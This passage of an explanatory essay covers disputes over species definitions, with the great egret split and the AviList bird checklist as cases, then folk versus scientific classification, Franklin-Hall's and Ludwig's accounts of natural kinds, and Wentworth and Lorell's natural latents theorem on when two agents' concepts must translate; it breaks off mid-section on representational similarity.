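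The type of evidence did matter. Many more taxonomists accepted the frog as a new species when shown differences in its mitochondrial DNA than when shown extra details of its anatomy. Taxonomists in low-income countries were more willing to accept anatomical evidence alone. Conix and colleagues suspect this is because these taxonomists can less often afford DNA tests and so have a stronger tradition of working without them.

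The researchers used the plant to test whether taxonomists' values affected their verdicts. Some biologists suspect colleagues of classifying threatened populations as separate species to win protection for them. In the planned comparison, telling respondents that the plant was threatened had no effect on whether they accepted it as a species. When the researchers later added more respondents from poorer countries, taxonomists in those countries seemed more willing to accept the threatened plant, but the researchers designed that analysis after collecting the data.

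The experiment has limits. Taxonomists seldom classify a flatworm from a 150-word description, many respondents were judging organisms outside their specialty, and the sample was not representative. Some of the disagreement may have come from limited evidence, since people agreed more about the frog when they had more information. Conix and colleagues doubt that more data would remove all of it, because two populations that have only just begun to diverge remain a borderline case however much anyone knows about them.

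If these results are right, a taxonomist's definition of "species" is a poor guide to which groups of animals that taxonomist will call a species. A machine meant to classify as taxonomists do would probably learn more from their past decisions than from their definitions, though its developers would still have to choose which taxonomists' decisions to use.

### Is there one thing behind all the definitions?

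The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1984 that biologists need several ways of sorting organisms into species because they ask several kinds of question. A biologist studying how a group came to exist has to sort organisms by descent, while one studying what stops two groups from interbreeding may sort them by their chromosomes. Kitcher saw no reason to treat either interest as the correct one.

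Marc Ereshefsky went further in 1992. Interbreeding holds some lineages together, a shared niche holds others together, and common descent marks out yet others. Ereshefsky argued that these are different kinds of thing that share a name, and that biologists should therefore replace the general word "species" with "biospecies", "ecospecies" or "phylospecies". This is pluralism about kinds, but it is less permissive than Dupré's version because only evolutionary processes, and not the classifications cooks use, create new kinds.

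Ereshefsky's proposal would help in a case like the oaks, which could be two ecospecies and one biospecies without contradiction. It would help less with the egrets, because AviList's rules commit it to the biological concept and the American society has long used that concept too. They would presumably still disagree about the number of biospecies. The flatworm results support the same conclusion, because people who already shared a concept still disagreed. None of this refutes pluralism, which is a claim about the world and not about why taxonomists disagree. But it suggests that more precise words would settle fewer disputes than Ereshefsky might have hoped.

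Michael Ghiselin argued in 1974, and David Hull in 1978, that a species is an individual, a particular thing with a beginning, a location and an end, like a nation or a single tree. Most of the other definitions assume that a species is a kind. On Ghiselin and Hull's view, an egret is part of its species somewhat as a branch is part of a tree. The parts don't need to share any feature, which would explain why biologists have never found an essence common to all members of a species. Their view also implies that an extinct species can't come back, even if something indistinguishable evolves later.

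In April 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf by editing the genes of grey wolves. If a species is defined by what its members are like, the claim depends on how closely the pups resemble the extinct animal. For Ghiselin and Hull, resemblance doesn't matter because the pups descend from grey wolves.

If "great egret" is the name of one historical thing, people who have to specify values could point to some great egrets and let ancestry determine which other birds are included, without listing any features. They would still have to say how far back to trace that ancestry, because all egrets share ancestors if one goes back far enough, and so do all herons. Pointing to a few birds doesn't settle whether to protect great egrets, all egrets or all herons.

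The most hopeful proposal comes from Kevin de Queiroz, who has argued since the late 1990s that biologists already agree on what species are, whichever concept they favour. They all think of a species as a lineage of populations that evolves separately from others. When a lineage splits, the two halves gradually acquire different colours, different niches and an inability to interbreed, in no fixed order. Mayr's followers had counted a new species from the point when the halves could no longer interbreed, and Van Valen from the point when they occupied different niches. De Queiroz would treat all these changes as evidence that a lineage has separated, rather than as part of the definition of a species.

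This explains the dispute over the egrets well. The black bills and rattling calls are evidence of separation, and AviList's committee can accept the definition and still want more evidence. This also fits the finding that taxonomists argue more over data than over theory.

But it doesn't remove the disagreement, because separation comes in degrees. The oaks are partly separate, since they exchange genes but stay different. Separation can also be temporary. If a storm blows a few birds to an island, they begin to evolve separately at once, but their descendants may rejoin the mainland population a century later, and nobody would want to call every such group a species. In 2017, Jeet Sukumaran and Lacey Knowles used simulated data to show that a popular statistical method for finding species in DNA also picks out isolated populations, because it can't distinguish those that will last from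 those that won't.

De Queiroz could reply that a correct definition can still leave borderline cases, as Boyd would expect. That seems fair, and the proposal probably does settle what "species" means. But people still disagree about where to draw the line between species, and they need that line to apply a law or follow an instruction.

### Eleven thousand birds, by vote

Surveys that concentrate on borderline cases can make taxonomy look more chaotic than it is. Ornithologists have come much closer to a single list than the philosophy suggests. For years they had four global checklists, which disagreed about hundreds of birds. In *AviList*, Rheindt, Donald and colleagues (2025) describe how experts from most of the major lists combined them into one, which appeared on 11 June 2025 with 11,131 species. The experts resolved more than 1,000 conflicts over which birds are species. Two of the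 old lists no longer receive independent taxonomic changes, and a third is being aligned with the new one.

The old lists had never differed much. *One avian taxonomic list to rule them all* (SMBAS Blog, 2025) reports that about six years earlier, the IOC World Bird List shared 91.5% of its species with all the others, and Howard and Moore shared 98%. Someone who thinks that most boundaries between species exist in nature could reasonably cite this agreement, because four groups of experts would not have agreed on nine species out of ten if classification were mostly a matter of taste.

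The experts were not independent of one another, though. The International Ornithologists' Union's *Working Group Avian Checklists* records that the IOC list started from Howard and Moore's classification, so those two lists agree partly because of copying.

A committee settled the remaining conflicts by vote, starting in 2020 with ducks, geese and swans and finishing in July 2024. AviList's (2026) rules provide for six to twelve members and a simple majority, with the chair deciding if a tie persists. They also fix the biological species concept in advance, so the committee never had to vote on which concept to use, the choice that most affects the total. AviList's 11,131 species are about 7,000 fewer than Barrowclough and colleagues estimated, and agreement within the committee does not affect that gap.

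A vote can still record a discovery. The red-eyed scimitar babbler, an Asian songbird, became a separate species only after researchers published evidence that its eyes are red where its relative's are whitish, and that the two sing different duets. Museum specimens show neither trait, as AviList points out. In other cases the committee did more than choose between existing lists. When it reviewed a conflict over some swallows, for instance, it merged one species into another and split off two more.

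One way to separate discovery from decision is to compare the results of two committees with the same evidence. The American society's committee allows such a comparison because it advises AviList but, as AviList explains, is not bound by AviList's rulings. In 2025 AviList listed the Hudsonian whimbrel, a long-billed American shorebird, as a species separate from its Eurasian relative. Birdwatchers had argued about this for years, and the conservation group Curlew Action's *Global checklist deems Hudsonian Whimbrel as distinct species* called the matter settled "for now". The American society made the same split in October 2026.

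The committees disagreed about the egret. They almost certainly knew of each other's evidence, because Pamela Rasmussen, one of the three ornithologists who proposed the American split, also sits on AviList's committee. Birdfolio reports that AviList is waiting until somebody has sorted out the Old World egrets. The committees differ over how much evidence to require before changing a list, and facts about egrets can't determine how much they should require. The dispute is also old. The American society's forerunner treated the American egret as a species in 1886 but had merged it with the Old World bird by 1931, and the society has now separated them again.

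So the conflicts were resolved partly by discovery and partly by decision, and it is hard to say in what proportion without seeing the votes. If the votes on most of the 1,000 cases were nearly unanimous, the evidence probably determined the results, while many narrow majorities would suggest that different members might have produced a different list. AviList plans to publish the votes once it has dealt with some copyright problems. AviList also states in its rules that the list is "not a prescriptive classification", which leaves ornithologists free to disagree with it, though people who need a list for some other purpose are in a weaker position to do so.

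### A law that protects *Ardea alba*

In the late nineteenth century, hunters nearly wiped out the great egret in the United States to supply plumes for women's hats. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918 now protects the birds on an official list. Suppose the list gave only the name *Ardea alba*, and someone looked it up in the American society's new checklist. That checklist uses the name for a bird that, in the United States, is a rare visitor to the western and central Aleutian Islands of Alaska. The law would then not cover nearly all the great egrets in the country, including the descendants of those that survived the plume hunting.

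No sensible judge would read it that way. On 1 October 2026, almost three weeks before the society published its decision, the US Fish and Wildlife Service also proposed an updated list that included the American egret. The protection should survive because people knew which birds the law was meant to protect and changed the wording to match. A computer program that checked each protected name against the latest checklist would have made the mistake, even though every entry it consulted was correct.

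How species are divided matters more when a list counts them or measures how rare they are. The Red List uses the bird classification of BirdLife International, a conservation organisation that is now adopting AviList's. Splitting a species can take threatened status away from some animals, as it may for one of the giraffes, but it can also give that status to others. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* warns that newly split species inevitably have smaller ranges and populations than the old ones, so many more of them meet the list's criteria for being threatened.

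AviList's biggest split shows how much difference this could make. Its committee divided the island thrush, a bird of scattered Pacific and Asian islands, into sixteen species. The Red List counts a species with fewer than 1,000 mature individuals as vulnerable for that reason alone. If there were 14,400 adult island thrushes, spread evenly among the sixteen species (the real numbers are different), each species would have 900 adults and count as vulnerable. As a single species, they would be far above the limit. A conservation agency that gave every threatened species an equal share of its money would go from spending nothing on these thrushes to spending sixteen shares, even though the number of birds had not changed.

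The reassessment has begun, but AviList expects it to take up to five years because hundreds of birds are affected. Until about 2030, the world's main checklist may recognize some birds as separate species that the Red List has not yet assessed separately.

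## Do people with different aims arrive at the same categories?

The two committees that disagreed about the great egret had similar training and wanted much the same thing from a list of birds. When people like that agree, it may be only because they learned to classify in the same way. Agreement between people with different aims, such as a hunter and a geneticist, is better evidence about the world.

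### Categories that serve many aims

Franklin-Hall's *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* defines natural kinds by this sort of agreement, after rejecting two simpler definitions. The simplest counts any grouping that helps us get what we want as a natural kind. Species qualify, since birdwatchers, epidemiologists and geneticists all find them useful. But if people's only aim were to pick out three particular ceiling fans and a geranium, those four objects would also qualify, and nobody believes they would be a natural kind.

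A better definition counts only the aims of describing, predicting and explaining. Kinds then stay fairly steady when scientists' interests change, partly because properties cluster, so scientists who study different features of animals will often group the animals in the same way. Some categories also help explain many different things. Snails and seals both have neurons, for example, so biologists who study very different behaviours need the category "neuron". But tooth wear can depend on local conditions, so an animal's teeth may resemble those of another species nearby more than those of its own species elsewhere. Scientists who studied only tooth wear would need different categories, and this definition would have to accept those categories as natural kinds.

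Franklin-Hall therefore makes steadiness part of the definition. A natural kind is a grouping that works well for actual inquirers and for most of their "neighbouring agents", imaginary inquirers with somewhat different scientific aims and mental capacities, though it need not be the best possible grouping for each of them. Franklin-Hall calls these categories bottlenecks because different aims lead to the same category, much as liquid from every part of a bottle flows into its neck. Constellations don't meet this definition, because sailors could have navigated just as well by dividing the stars differently, and neighbouring agents who had grown up with other constellations would prefer their own.

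For Franklin-Hall, being a natural kind is largely a matter of degree. A kind is more objective the more points of view would lead to it. In an invented example, "neuron" might serve 95 of 100 inquirers well, while a category based on tooth wear serves five. Other categories would fall in between, and the scores would change with a different hundred inquirers, so somebody has to decide whom to include. Franklin-Hall thinks people can see intuitively that an inquirer who shares all our aims except an interest in wombats is closer to us than one who studies only how fast animals move.

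Franklin-Hall classes the account as anti-realist because people decide how close an inquirer must be to count as a neighbour, and that affects which kinds are natural. The definition itself also depends on us, since it is correct only because it fits what we want from a theory of kinds, such as categories that later generations can still use.

Franklin-Hall accepts this because realists seem to need a great deal of luck to find the real kinds. Scientists' interests influence their categories. Hendry suggests, for example, that chemists who had cared more about reaction speed might have classified elements partly by weight. If the real kinds do not depend on our interests, it looks like a coincidence that our interests led us to them. A realist might say that the wrong interests would eventually lead to bad predictions. Franklin-Hall replies that a scientist who cared only about the coarsest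 patterns would use categories very unlike ours and still succeed by their own standards. But realists can borrow from the account to answer that if properties cluster so strongly that most interests lead to the same categories, it is not much of a coincidence that ours did.

In *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds*, Ludwig objects that nobody can measure how similar two inquirers are without first deciding which aims matter. The wombat example is easy because one inquirer shares nearly all our aims and the other almost none. It is much harder to say whether an ecologist is more similar to a geneticist or to a Maya farmer who knows the same forest. The inquirers most similar to a Tzeltal Maya mushroom gatherer are people in the next village, and by their standards a purely local category of mushroom might be a natural kind.

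Franklin-Hall can reply that an anti-realist never promised an objective measure of distance. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it means we can no longer expect the account to produce a single list of kinds. Ludwig just names the groups of people being compared. Naming them is probably enough for someone trying to state values, who needs a category to work for particular people and a particular AI system.

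### Gaps in nature or habits of the eye

Human cultures offer a partial test, since they have different aims and many developed their categories without much contact. Ludwig, in *Revamping the Metaphysics of Ethnobiological Classification*, recounts that the biologist Ernst Mayr spent several months with hunters in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea, who had 136 names for the 137 bird species in the area. Jared Diamond reported a similar result in 1966 for the Fore, another people of New Guinea. Of 110 Fore bird categories, 85% corresponded exactly to zoologists' categories. Diamond took this to show "the objective reality of the gaps separating sympatric species".

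"Sympatric" means living in the same place, which makes the finding easier to reconcile with the disputes over egrets and island thrushes. Those disputes were about populations that live apart, whereas the Fore had to name only the birds around them, and species that live in the same place are usually easy to tell apart.

The anthropologist Brent Berlin made Diamond's explanation into a general theory. While studying how the Tzeltal of southern Mexico classify plants, Berlin received a copy of Harold Conklin's work on the Hanunóo of the Philippines and found that the two systems were very similar. Berlin's explanation was that living things come in objectively separate groups, which people everywhere notice. In a favourite classroom demonstration, Berlin emptied a basket of bird skins from Peru onto a table and asked a student to sort them. The student's piles matched the categories of ornithologists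 and of the Huambisa and Aguaruna, the peoples from whom the skins had come.

The demonstration may make agreement look easier than it is. Stringer (2024), in *Folkbiology in endangered languages*, points out that the students could judge the birds only by appearance. They could not have sorted the skins by song, diet or how people use the feathers.

Scott Atran, another anthropologist, proposed instead that people agree because they perceive and think in the same ways. Many languages have a word for "tree", for example, although trees do not form a single group in scientific classification. Atran also saw a way to compare the two explanations. Scientists once classified organisms mostly by visible features, but now try to classify them by ancestry. If folk categories fit the older classifications better, the agreement may show "the continuing hold of common sense on science" rather than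 a shared discovery.

Wilson and Kemp (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, compared scientific classification with bird names from three unrelated languages: Anindilyakwa in northern Australia, Tlingit in Alaska and Zapotec in Mexico. They focused on everyday categories at about the level of "duck" or "pigeon", which anthropologists call folk generics. One Anindilyakwa category, *yukwurrijija*, covers four species: two kites, the little eagle and the black falcon. The 1974 Clements checklist, a standard list of the world's birds, put all four in one order, but the 2023 edition, which draws on genetic evidence, no longer groups them that way.

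They first counted how many folk categories corresponded exactly to a single species, genus or larger group in the checklist. In every language, at least 70% did. The two editions of the checklist matched the folk categories about equally well. Five Anindilyakwa categories fitted the 1974 edition better, four fitted the 2023 edition better and the other 68 fitted both equally.

For each language, they then tried to predict whether each pair of bird species shared a name. They compared predictions based on the two checklists, evolutionary trees and eleven body measurements, such as weight and beak length, which stood in for how similar the birds look. The table shows a score called the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards accurate predictions and penalises complicated models. Lower scores are better, and researchers usually treat a difference of more than ten as strong evidence for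 the lower-scoring model.

| Basis for the prediction | Anindilyakwa | Tlingit | Zapotec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 checklist | 2,678 | 485 | 1,593 |
| 2023 checklist | 2,774 | 528 | 1,604 |
| Evolutionary trees | 3,085 | 686 | 2,060 |
| Body measurements | 2,984 | 609 | 1,938 |
| 1974 checklist and body measurements | 2,396 | 439 | 1,478 |

The older checklist predicted shared bird names better than the newer one in all three languages, and adding body measurements improved the predictions further. For example, the little eagle and the whistling kite belong to different families in the 1974 checklist. Their predicted chance of sharing a name was 39% based on that checklist alone and 66% with body measurements added. Wilson and Kemp conclude that shared human perception explains the results better than the structure of the world does.

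That conclusion seems a little too strong. Most of the folk categories matched both editions, so we can't use them to choose between the explanations. Counting pairs also gives large categories a lot of weight, since a category of twelve species contributes 66 pairs and a category of two contributes only one. This weighting may be why the editions differed here and not in the first comparison. And the length of a bird's beak is as much a fact about the world as its ancestry. The study is good evidence that people group birds by bodily form when form and ancestry conflict, but weaker evidence that only humans would do so.

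Local people have also noticed differences that scientists missed. The Irula of southern India distinguished eight grasses in a genus where botanists recognised seven, and DNA tests supported the eighth. The Iban of Borneo had long distinguished two kinds of Marang tree before a genetic study led Western scientists to do the same. Shared habits of perception don't explain these cases well, because the botanists had the same habits and still missed the differences.

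### Why the cassowary is not a bird

The Karam (or Kalam) of New Guinea know their birds as well as the Fore do. According to the Brazilian birdwatching blog A Passarinhóloga, they had names for nearly all of the roughly 180 species around them. They grouped birds with bats under the name *yakt*, but put the cassowary, a huge flightless bird, in a category of its own, *kobtiy*.

The anthropologist Ralph Bulmer wanted to know why the Kalam of New Guinea don't class the cassowary as a bird. A cassowary can't fly and doesn't look much like other birds, but Bulmer thought its special relationship to people also mattered. Atlas Obscura's *This Language Is Only Used When Collecting Nuts in New Guinea* explains that in Kalam myth the cassowary is a cousin of human beings. It is also one of the few things for which people must switch to a special vocabulary that they otherwise use when gathering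 pandanus nuts. The Kalam and zoologists agree that the cassowary differs from every other animal in the forest, but disagree about which larger group, if any, it belongs to.

People often agree less about categories broader than everyday ones. In the Zapotec village of San Miguel Tiltepec, the closest word to "bird" covers 109 of the 209 local species that villagers recognise. It leaves out hummingbirds, which are too small, and hawks, which are too large. Another category contains birds that call at night and that villagers believe warn of bad luck.

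People often make finer distinctions than scientists do below the species level. Conklin recorded more than 1,800 separate Hanunóo plant categories in an area where botanists counted fewer than 1,300 species, so the Hanunóo must have been dividing some species. Agreement with scientific categories also varies by organism. Studies found that 92% of the Tzeltal's everyday vertebrate categories matched scientific ones, compared with 61% of their plant categories. Berlin had reported only 34% for Tzeltal plant names in 1966, before he settled on the theory of objective gaps. Some of these differences reflect what the researchers chose to count.

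Many categories also depend on what people do with things. The Tzeltal use *bol lu'* for mushrooms that are inedible, poisonous or unknown. The Kayapó of Brazil distinguish 56 types of bee by features such as their nests, aggression and honey quality. The Cherokee have a category, "smeller", for strong-smelling plants that botanists place in four families.

The same people can use several systems at once. English speakers, for example, know that a tomato is a fruit but treat it as a vegetable when they shop. The Kaluli of New Guinea classify birds mostly by appearance, into many familiar groups, but they also sort them by sound into those that whistle, those that weep and five other groups. One Kaluli man told the anthropologist Steven Feld, "to you they are birds, to me they are voices in the forest". As Stringer argues, a match between one folk system and a scientific one doesn't show that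 people have only one way of classifying animals.

### Why agreement and disagreement occur together

People can agree about categories without caring about any of the same properties. Suppose a zoologist identifies jaguars by anatomy and genes, and a villager cares only about which animals attack people and what to do on meeting one. They will still pick out the same animals. In Ludwig's comparison with stamp collecting, by contrast, agreement depends on caring about the same properties. Two collectors who both sort by country and date will produce similar albums, while a third who sorts only by colour will not.

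Ludwig uses Slater's idea of a stable property cluster to explain why people with different aims can form the same categories. A jaguar's genes, anatomy and behaviour occur together so reliably that some of them are a good guide to the rest. A zoologist and a villager therefore start from different parts of the cluster but arrive at the same category. Stamps don't form such a cluster, because a stamp's colour is a poor guide to its country.

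The explanation also allows for disagreement. Sometimes there is no cluster to find, as with *bol lu'*, whose mushrooms have little in common except being useless to the Tzeltal. Sometimes only one group has noticed the cluster, as with the Irula grass before the DNA tests. A cluster may also exist only in one place. The Tzeltal category *tsa' wakax* covers small, brown, inedible mushrooms with thin stalks that grow in grassland between June and October. In the highlands of Chiapas, someone who notices the colour, stalk and habitat can probably infer the rest, but elsewhere a mushroom that looks similar might have quite different properties.

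Finally, both groups may know about a cluster, but only one may have much use for it. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala, like the Karam, put bats and birds together. Besides flying, bats and birds tend to have light bones, similar predators and similar diets, and both spread seeds. Atran suggested that so many ramón trees may grow in Maya ruins because bats live there. A category for flying animals that spread seeds could help anyone trying to understand the forest, though it would be little help in reconstructing mammals' ancestry.

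Ludwig combines clusters with Franklin-Hall's bottlenecks to grade the examples:

| Category | Properties cluster locally | Properties cluster more widely | Useful to both local people and scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Irula grass | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bats and birds together | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Tsa' wakax* | Yes | No | No |
| *Bol lu'* | No | No | No |

This view fits the evidence better than the claim that everyone discovers the same kinds or that each culture invents its own. But it can explain almost any result, so agreement or disagreement about names alone can't test it. To test it, researchers would need to measure how tightly properties cluster and then use that to predict which categories people will share. Wilson and Kemp's body measurements could be a start.

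If Ludwig is right, people with different aims should agree most on how to classify things whose properties are closely linked, in many places, and in ways that matter to everyone. Mammals and birds often meet these conditions. In *Ethnoontology*, Ludwig and Weiskopf (2019) call the result "partially overlapping ontologies". A hunter and a conservation scientist can work together to count a hunted species even if they classify soils, landscapes and spirits differently.

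The overlap may not include the categories that matter most for stating values. Ludwig and Weiskopf report that the Nayaka of South India treat certain animals, stones, hills and knives as *devaru*, beings with which people can have something like social relationships. Some critics think anthropologists have mistaken metaphors for beliefs in such cases. If the beliefs are genuine, a Nayaka villager and a European lawyer could classify every bird in a forest the same way and still disagree about which beings they had to consider before cutting the forest down. Ludwig warns that it is hard to generalise from disputes about what counts as a bird to disputes about what counts as a person.

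### Everyone in the sample is human

The people in these studies want different things, but they differ much less in what they can notice. They see roughly the same colours, hear roughly the same sounds and are about the same size. All of them can see a jaguar and have reason to avoid it. They also need to eat, so people who had never met could have similar reasons to tell animals apart. Ludwig and Weiskopf point out that hunters in the Amazon and the Congo may arrive at similar categories because they have similar concerns.

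Franklin-Hall's neighbouring agents can differ from us in their capacities as well as their aims, and comparisons between cultures hardly test the effect of different capacities. The villager in Ludwig's example, like us, has a body that a jaguar can injure. A classifier without a body might still learn to recognise jaguars, since their properties cluster whether or not anyone is in danger, but it would lack one of the most common human reasons to recognise them.

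Differences in senses could lead to different categories. Anindilyakwa speakers group the falcon with the kites, as did ornithologists who relied mainly on what they could see. A classifier that worked only from DNA would have little reason to group them together, even if it could identify each species perfectly.

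## When must two agents' concepts be translatable?

An AI system without a human body or human senses might predict the same things as people do without sharing their concepts. Quine argued in 1975 that two theories can imply exactly the same observations and still give completely different accounts of what lies behind them.

Suppose Alice and Bob have watched the same loaded die for a long time. Alice's model contains six numbers, one for the chance of each face. Bob's model is a large neural network that has learned to predict the rolls. They would accept the same bets, but none of the many numbers inside Bob's network is labelled "chance of a six". The example comes from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an informal guide to a theorem about when Bob's model must still contain Alice's concept. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents the theorem to mathematicians as a first answer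 to the question of whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours cannot express.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem grew out of a broader conjecture by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. It combines three claims:

1. The world abstracts well, meaning that compact summaries of it are enough to predict most of what matters elsewhere.
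2. Human concepts are mostly summaries of this sort.
3. Many other kinds of mind will converge on the same summaries.

In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth used a water bottle to show what such a summary looks like. The bottle has an enormous number of particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation, with a few more for the lid. Wentworth explains that noise wipes out most information before it travels far. In a world like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbours, information still matters a long way off only if each step along the way preserves it almost perfectly.

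Air molecules collide so often that nobody could predict the speed of a particular molecule an hour from now without impossibly exact knowledge of how all of them are moving. The best anyone can do is give a range of likely speeds, which depends on the temperature. A far more intelligent agent would face the same limit, so it would need something like temperature too.

Wentworth also points to how quickly babies learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images made of a million black or white dots, and any set of those images could be the meaning of "apple". A learner that favoured no set over any other would have to see every image labelled, but babies seem to need only one or two apples. Something must be narrowing down the options, as the ugly duckling theorem would lead us to expect. But all babies have human brains, so this is better evidence that people will agree with each other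 than that a machine will agree with them.

Wentworth does not think good performance alone would lead machines to share people's concepts. An agent could encrypt its sensory input, carry the encrypted data through the middle of its calculations and decrypt it at the end. It would act just as well, but people would recognise nothing inside it. Wentworth expects natural abstractions to come from something more, such as a tendency of training and evolution to favour designs that still work after small changes.

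### The theorem

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked the narrower question of when a translation between two agents' concepts must exist. They assume that the agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. For the die, X₁ could be the first 500 rolls and X₂ the next 500. Alice explains these observations with a latent variable L, and Bob with a latent variable M. Each latent variable may be a collection of numbers.

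Both latent variables have to satisfy a condition called mediation. Once someone knows L, learning X₁ is no further help in predicting X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

The same must hold for M. The die's bias satisfies this condition. Someone who does not know the bias and sees many sixes in the first 500 rolls should expect many in the next 500, but someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the later rolls from the earlier ones.

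The other condition is redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to work out L. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is redundant in this sense if X₁ and X₂ are patches of a photograph that each show part of the frame. A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

According to the theorem, Alice can be sure that L is a function of M, whatever latent variable Bob uses, if and only if L is a natural latent. "A function of M" means that anyone who knew the value of M could in principle work out the value of L.

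A natural latent must translate because otherwise some value of M would leave open whether the bicycle is red or green. X₁ and X₂ each reveal the colour on their own, so each could then be a red patch or a green patch. But the patches are independent given M, so sometimes one would be red and the other green. Redundancy rules this out, so M must settle the colour. Less formally, anything that fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ must determine whatever they have in common.

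Nothing else has this guarantee, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as the latent variable. Once X₁ is known, there is nothing left to learn about it, so it is independent of X₂. The same argument works for X₂. If L has to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must satisfy redundancy, meaning it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

Bob's latent variable M may contain more information than Alice's natural latent L. Any mediator contains all the information in a natural latent, which in turn contains all the information in any redundant variable. If M is also a natural latent, then L and M carry exactly the same information, and Alice and Bob differ only in how they label it.

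The theorem helps show when the two models of a river's fish catch, one based on breeding populations and the other on water temperature, must share a concept. They can agree about next year's catch without sharing any, because a single forecast puts few constraints on how a model works. But suppose both had to predict a survey of young fish upstream as well as the catch downstream, and either result alone was enough to work out the size of the breeding population. If the temperature model's latent variables fully explained the connection between the two results, they would have to encode the size of the breeding population in some form.

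### Three coins, and a noisy copy

Three fair coins, S, A and B, give two observations, X₁ = (S, A) and X₂ = (S, B). S is a natural latent because it appears in both observations and because the remaining parts, A and B, are independent once S is known. Any latent variable that Bob can use must therefore determine S.

Suppose Alice uses the pair (S, A) instead. This still satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because X₂ contains no information about A. Bob might use (S, B), which supports exactly the same predictions, and nobody could work out A from Bob's pair. The S part of Alice's concept is sure to translate, but A is a detail of X₁ that Bob doesn't need to record.

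Ordinary noise is enough to rule out exact natural latents. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Redundancy requires functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂). But every combination of heads and tails sometimes occurs, so f₁(heads) and f₁(tails) must each equal both f₂(heads) and f₂(tails). Both functions must therefore always give the same value. A constant latent variable carries no information, so it cannot explain why X₁ and X₂ agree 90% of the time, and no exact natural latent exists.

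Wentworth and Lorell therefore also prove an approximate version. It measures uncertainty in bits, with a fair coin toss counting as one bit, and H(L | X₂) is the uncertainty about L that remains, on average, after someone sees X₂. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty about L that either observation leaves, and let ε_med measure how far Bob's latent variable falls short of making the observations independent. Then

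H(L | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

For the noisy copy, let L be X₁. Seeing X₂ leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X₁, so the theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent variable leaves at most 0.94 bits of uncertainty about L. That bound is almost useless, because L contains only one bit. A more careful calculation lowers it to 0.47 bits, but it can't go lower because Bob might use X₂ as his latent variable.

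The guarantee improves quickly with more redundancy. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each consist of nine readings of a hidden coin, each wrong 10% of the time. A majority vote among nine readings is wrong less than once in a thousand times, so either set alone leaves at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the coin. Any latent variable that makes the two sets independent must then leave at most about 0.02 bits of uncertainty about the coin.

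In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol tosses a biased coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. At the start, Carol considers every possible bias equally likely. The two medians will almost always match unless the coin is close to fair. A thousand tosses determine the bias to within roughly 0.03 either way, so the median is in real doubt for only about 6% of possible coins, and the uncertainty for those is about one bit. That suggests an average uncertainty of 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. The bias mediates perfectly between the two sets of tosses, so by the theorem it determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

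### What the guarantee leaves out

Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂, but Bob's latent variable must explain the whole connection between the two. A translation that exists in principle may still be of little use. If X₁ is a photograph and Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent variable, that variable is just a list of pixels. The pixels determine whether the animal in the picture is a giraffe, but a memory card can store them without having the concept "giraffe".

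The theorem measures information without accounting for the computation needed to extract it. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them can take longer than anyone can wait. Similarly, a network might contain all the information needed to identify giraffes, scattered across millions of numbers, without ever using it to make a decision.

The theorem does give engineers a way to check a candidate translation. Suppose they find some activity inside Bob's network that makes the two batches of rolls independent and that can be estimated from either batch. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that this activity must then encode approximately what Alice calls the die's bias, even if the engineers don't understand the rest of the network.

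It is less clear whether natural latents exist for the concepts people use to state their values. Either an animal's anatomy or its genes would be enough to identify it as a jaguar, and the same clustering lets a villager and a zoologist pick out the same animals. But "jaguar" fails mediation. Some jaguars are black because of a gene variant, so genes help to predict coat colour even among animals known to be jaguars. One could add coat colour to the latent variable, but then one would have to add size, and so on. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* accepts that concepts such as "car" and "tree" probably need structures built from several latent variables. "Honest" might be harder still, because one remark seldom reveals whether a speaker is honest, though each of two long records of the speaker's remarks might.

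The theory's main weakness is that it shows what follows if good summaries exist, but not why the world should contain them. Some of Wentworth's earlier results had a further problem, because they applied only to infinitely many variables or in the limit of infinite distance. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theory about what survives at infinite distance would leave out most of what people care about. The 2025 theorem fixes this second problem, since it works for two ordinary observations and quantifies the error, but why good summaries should exist is still an open question.

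There could also be too many natural latents. Relaxing the conditions enough to admit trees and windows may also admit a vast number of other summaries, and which of these an agent used would depend on its design, training and goals. Wentworth and Lorell reply that a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains a connection, so a system that has to make predictions with limited capacity should tend to form it. That seems plausible, but they offer it as an intuition and have not proved it.

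### Nearly equal predictions

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observations, but two separately trained networks hardly ever agree exactly about anything. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied what happens when the agreement is only close. They considered networks that turn each input x into a vector f(x) and have another vector g(y) for each possible answer y. The probability of an answer is

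p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (the sum of the same expression over all answers)

so an answer is more likely the more closely its vector lines up with the input's. Many image classifiers work like this, and so do language models such as GPT-2, whose possible answers are the next word or piece of a word.

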